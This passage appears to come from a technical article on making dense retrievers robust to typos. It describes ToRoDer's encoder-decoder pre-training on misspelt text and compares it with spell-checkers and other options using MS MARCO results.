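BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia, which contain few typos. ToRoDer, Zhuang and colleagues' method, trains it further on misspelt text before fine-tuning it for retrieval. Li and colleagues suggest that large language models may already have been trained on similar text from the web.

The pre-training uses two networks: BERT with its 12 layers as the encoder, and a decoder with only two layers. For a passage that contains "the climate of sydney is mild", it works like this:

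1. A program hides about 30% of the tokens, mostly with blanks, and misspells another 30%. The encoder might receive "the climate of sydeny is ___".
2. The encoder turns this text into a single vector.
3. The decoder receives that vector and the original text with all the hidden and misspelt words blanked out: "the climate of ___ is ___".
4. The encoder predicts the words hidden from it, and the decoder predicts every blank, including the correct spelling of "sydney".

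If v is the encoder's vector, M the set of words hidden from the encoder and M′ the set of blanks in the decoder's text, the loss is

L = −(1/|M|) · Σ log P(xᵢ | damaged text) − (1/|M′|) · Σ log P(xᵢ | v, text with blanks).

The first sum runs over M and the second over M′. Because the decoder is weak and more than half of its text is missing, it cannot fill the blanks well from the surrounding words unless v contains the missing information. Training therefore teaches the encoder to produce a vector that represents "sydney" even when the text contains "sydeny". After pre-training, developers discard the decoder and fine-tune the encoder as a retriever.

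#### What the pre-training adds

Zhuang and colleagues tested each part separately on MS MARCO, with the same irrelevant passages in fine-tuning:

| Pre-training | Fine-tuning | MRR@10 with typos (clean) |
|---|---|---|
| Fill in blanks, no decoder | Clean queries | 0.199 (0.370) |
| Fill in blanks and correct typos, no decoder | Clean queries | 0.317 (0.365) |
| With decoder, no typos | Clean queries | 0.198 (0.378) |
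| With decoder, no typos | Self-teaching | 0.274 (0.374) |
| ToRoDer | Clean queries | 0.330 (0.377) |
| ToRoDer | Self-teaching | 0.351 (0.377) |

Typos in pre-training added 0.132, more than the 0.076 from typos in fine-tuning. Using typos in both stages added 0.153, which is less than the sum of the separate gains, but self-teaching still added 0.021 after ToRoDer's pre-training.

The decoder matters less than correcting the typos. Having BERT correct misspelt words without a decoder raised the score from 0.199 to 0.317, so developers could try this simpler version first.

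Misspelling 10% of the words brought most of the benefit. The gain levelled off at 30%, and beyond that the score on clean queries began to fall.

Two more rounds of fine-tuning, with harder irrelevant passages and a re-ranker as the teacher, raised ToRoDer's scores to 0.383 on misspelt queries and 0.408 on clean ones. The method requires a lot of computation. Pre-training ran on eight A100 graphics processors for 80,000 steps of 2,048 texts each, or about 19 passes through the MS MARCO passages.

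#### With and without a spell-checker

Zhuang and colleagues compared ToRoDer with SimLM, another strong BERT retriever, behind Microsoft's spell-checker:

| System | MS MARCO, MRR@10 | DL-Typo, nDCG@10 |
|---|---|---|
| SimLM alone | 0.236 (0.410) | 0.299 (0.671) |
| Spell-checker and SimLM | 0.384 (0.408) | 0.659 (0.679) |
| ToRoDer alone | 0.383 (0.408) | 0.598 (0.684) |

ToRoDer matched the spell-checker on generated typos without the delay that spell-checking adds. It scored lower on the real typos in DL-Typo, but the difference was not statistically significant with 60 queries. Many of the passages these retrievers returned for DL-Typo had no relevance judgement, so the scores are only approximate.

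They did not run ToRoDer behind the spell-checker. If every correction were perfect, ToRoDer would reach its clean scores, a gain of 0.025 on MS MARCO and 0.086 on DL-Typo. A spell-checker could therefore still help with real typos, even with the most robust of these retrievers.

#### Real typos in training

Another test used 31,719 queries from a commercial search engine, each with about six misspelt versions that users had typed. ToRoDer's MRR@10 on the misspelt versions was 0.744 after self-teaching with generated typos and 0.775 with real ones. CoCondenser, a retriever pre-trained without typos, scored 0.619 and 0.656.

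A dense retriever thus did better when trained on real typos than on typos from the five random operations, but ToRoDer's pre-training made a bigger difference. When Zhuang and colleagues also pre-trained ToRoDer on the search engine's own passages and used all three rounds of fine-tuning, it reached 0.779 with generated typos alone. The engine's spell-checker supplied the clean versions of the queries, so the test probably leaves out typos that are hard to correct.

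### Choosing between the options

Developers who already run a good spell-checker should keep it and find out which typos still cause failures before retraining. For those without one, plain augmentation is the easiest change to the retriever and adds no delay at query time. CharacterBERT suits a new small retriever that will be trained on noise anyway, and ToRoDer suits a team with the resources to do its own pre-training. The gains below would probably be smaller for large general-purpose retrievers.

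Each gain is the change in MRR@10 on misspelt MS MARCO queries relative to a comparable retriever in the same experiment. Small differences between rows mean little because the gains come from different experiments.

| Option | What needs retraining | Extra delay per query | Gain on misspelt queries | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise training with BERT | Retriever; new index | None | +0.084 (augmentation) to +0.117 (DST) | Typos in rare names still do harm |
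| Online spell-checker | Nothing | About 270–440 ms | +0.114 to +0.148 | Wrong corrections of names and rare terms |
| Dictionary spell-checker | Nothing | Not measured | +0.062 to +0.070 | Worse results for correct queries |
| ToCoTR's correction stage | Retriever; new index | About 1 ms | +0.026 on top of self-teaching | Extra training for a modest gain |
| CharacterBERT | Retriever; new index | About 0.2 ms | +0.019 alone, +0.145 with DST | Little benefit without noise training |
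| ToRoDer's pre-training | Encoder and retriever; new index | None | +0.132 alone, +0.153 with self-teaching | High computing cost |
| Byte-level language model | Language model | Depends on the model; longer sequences | No retrieval result | Slower answers and some lost knowledge |
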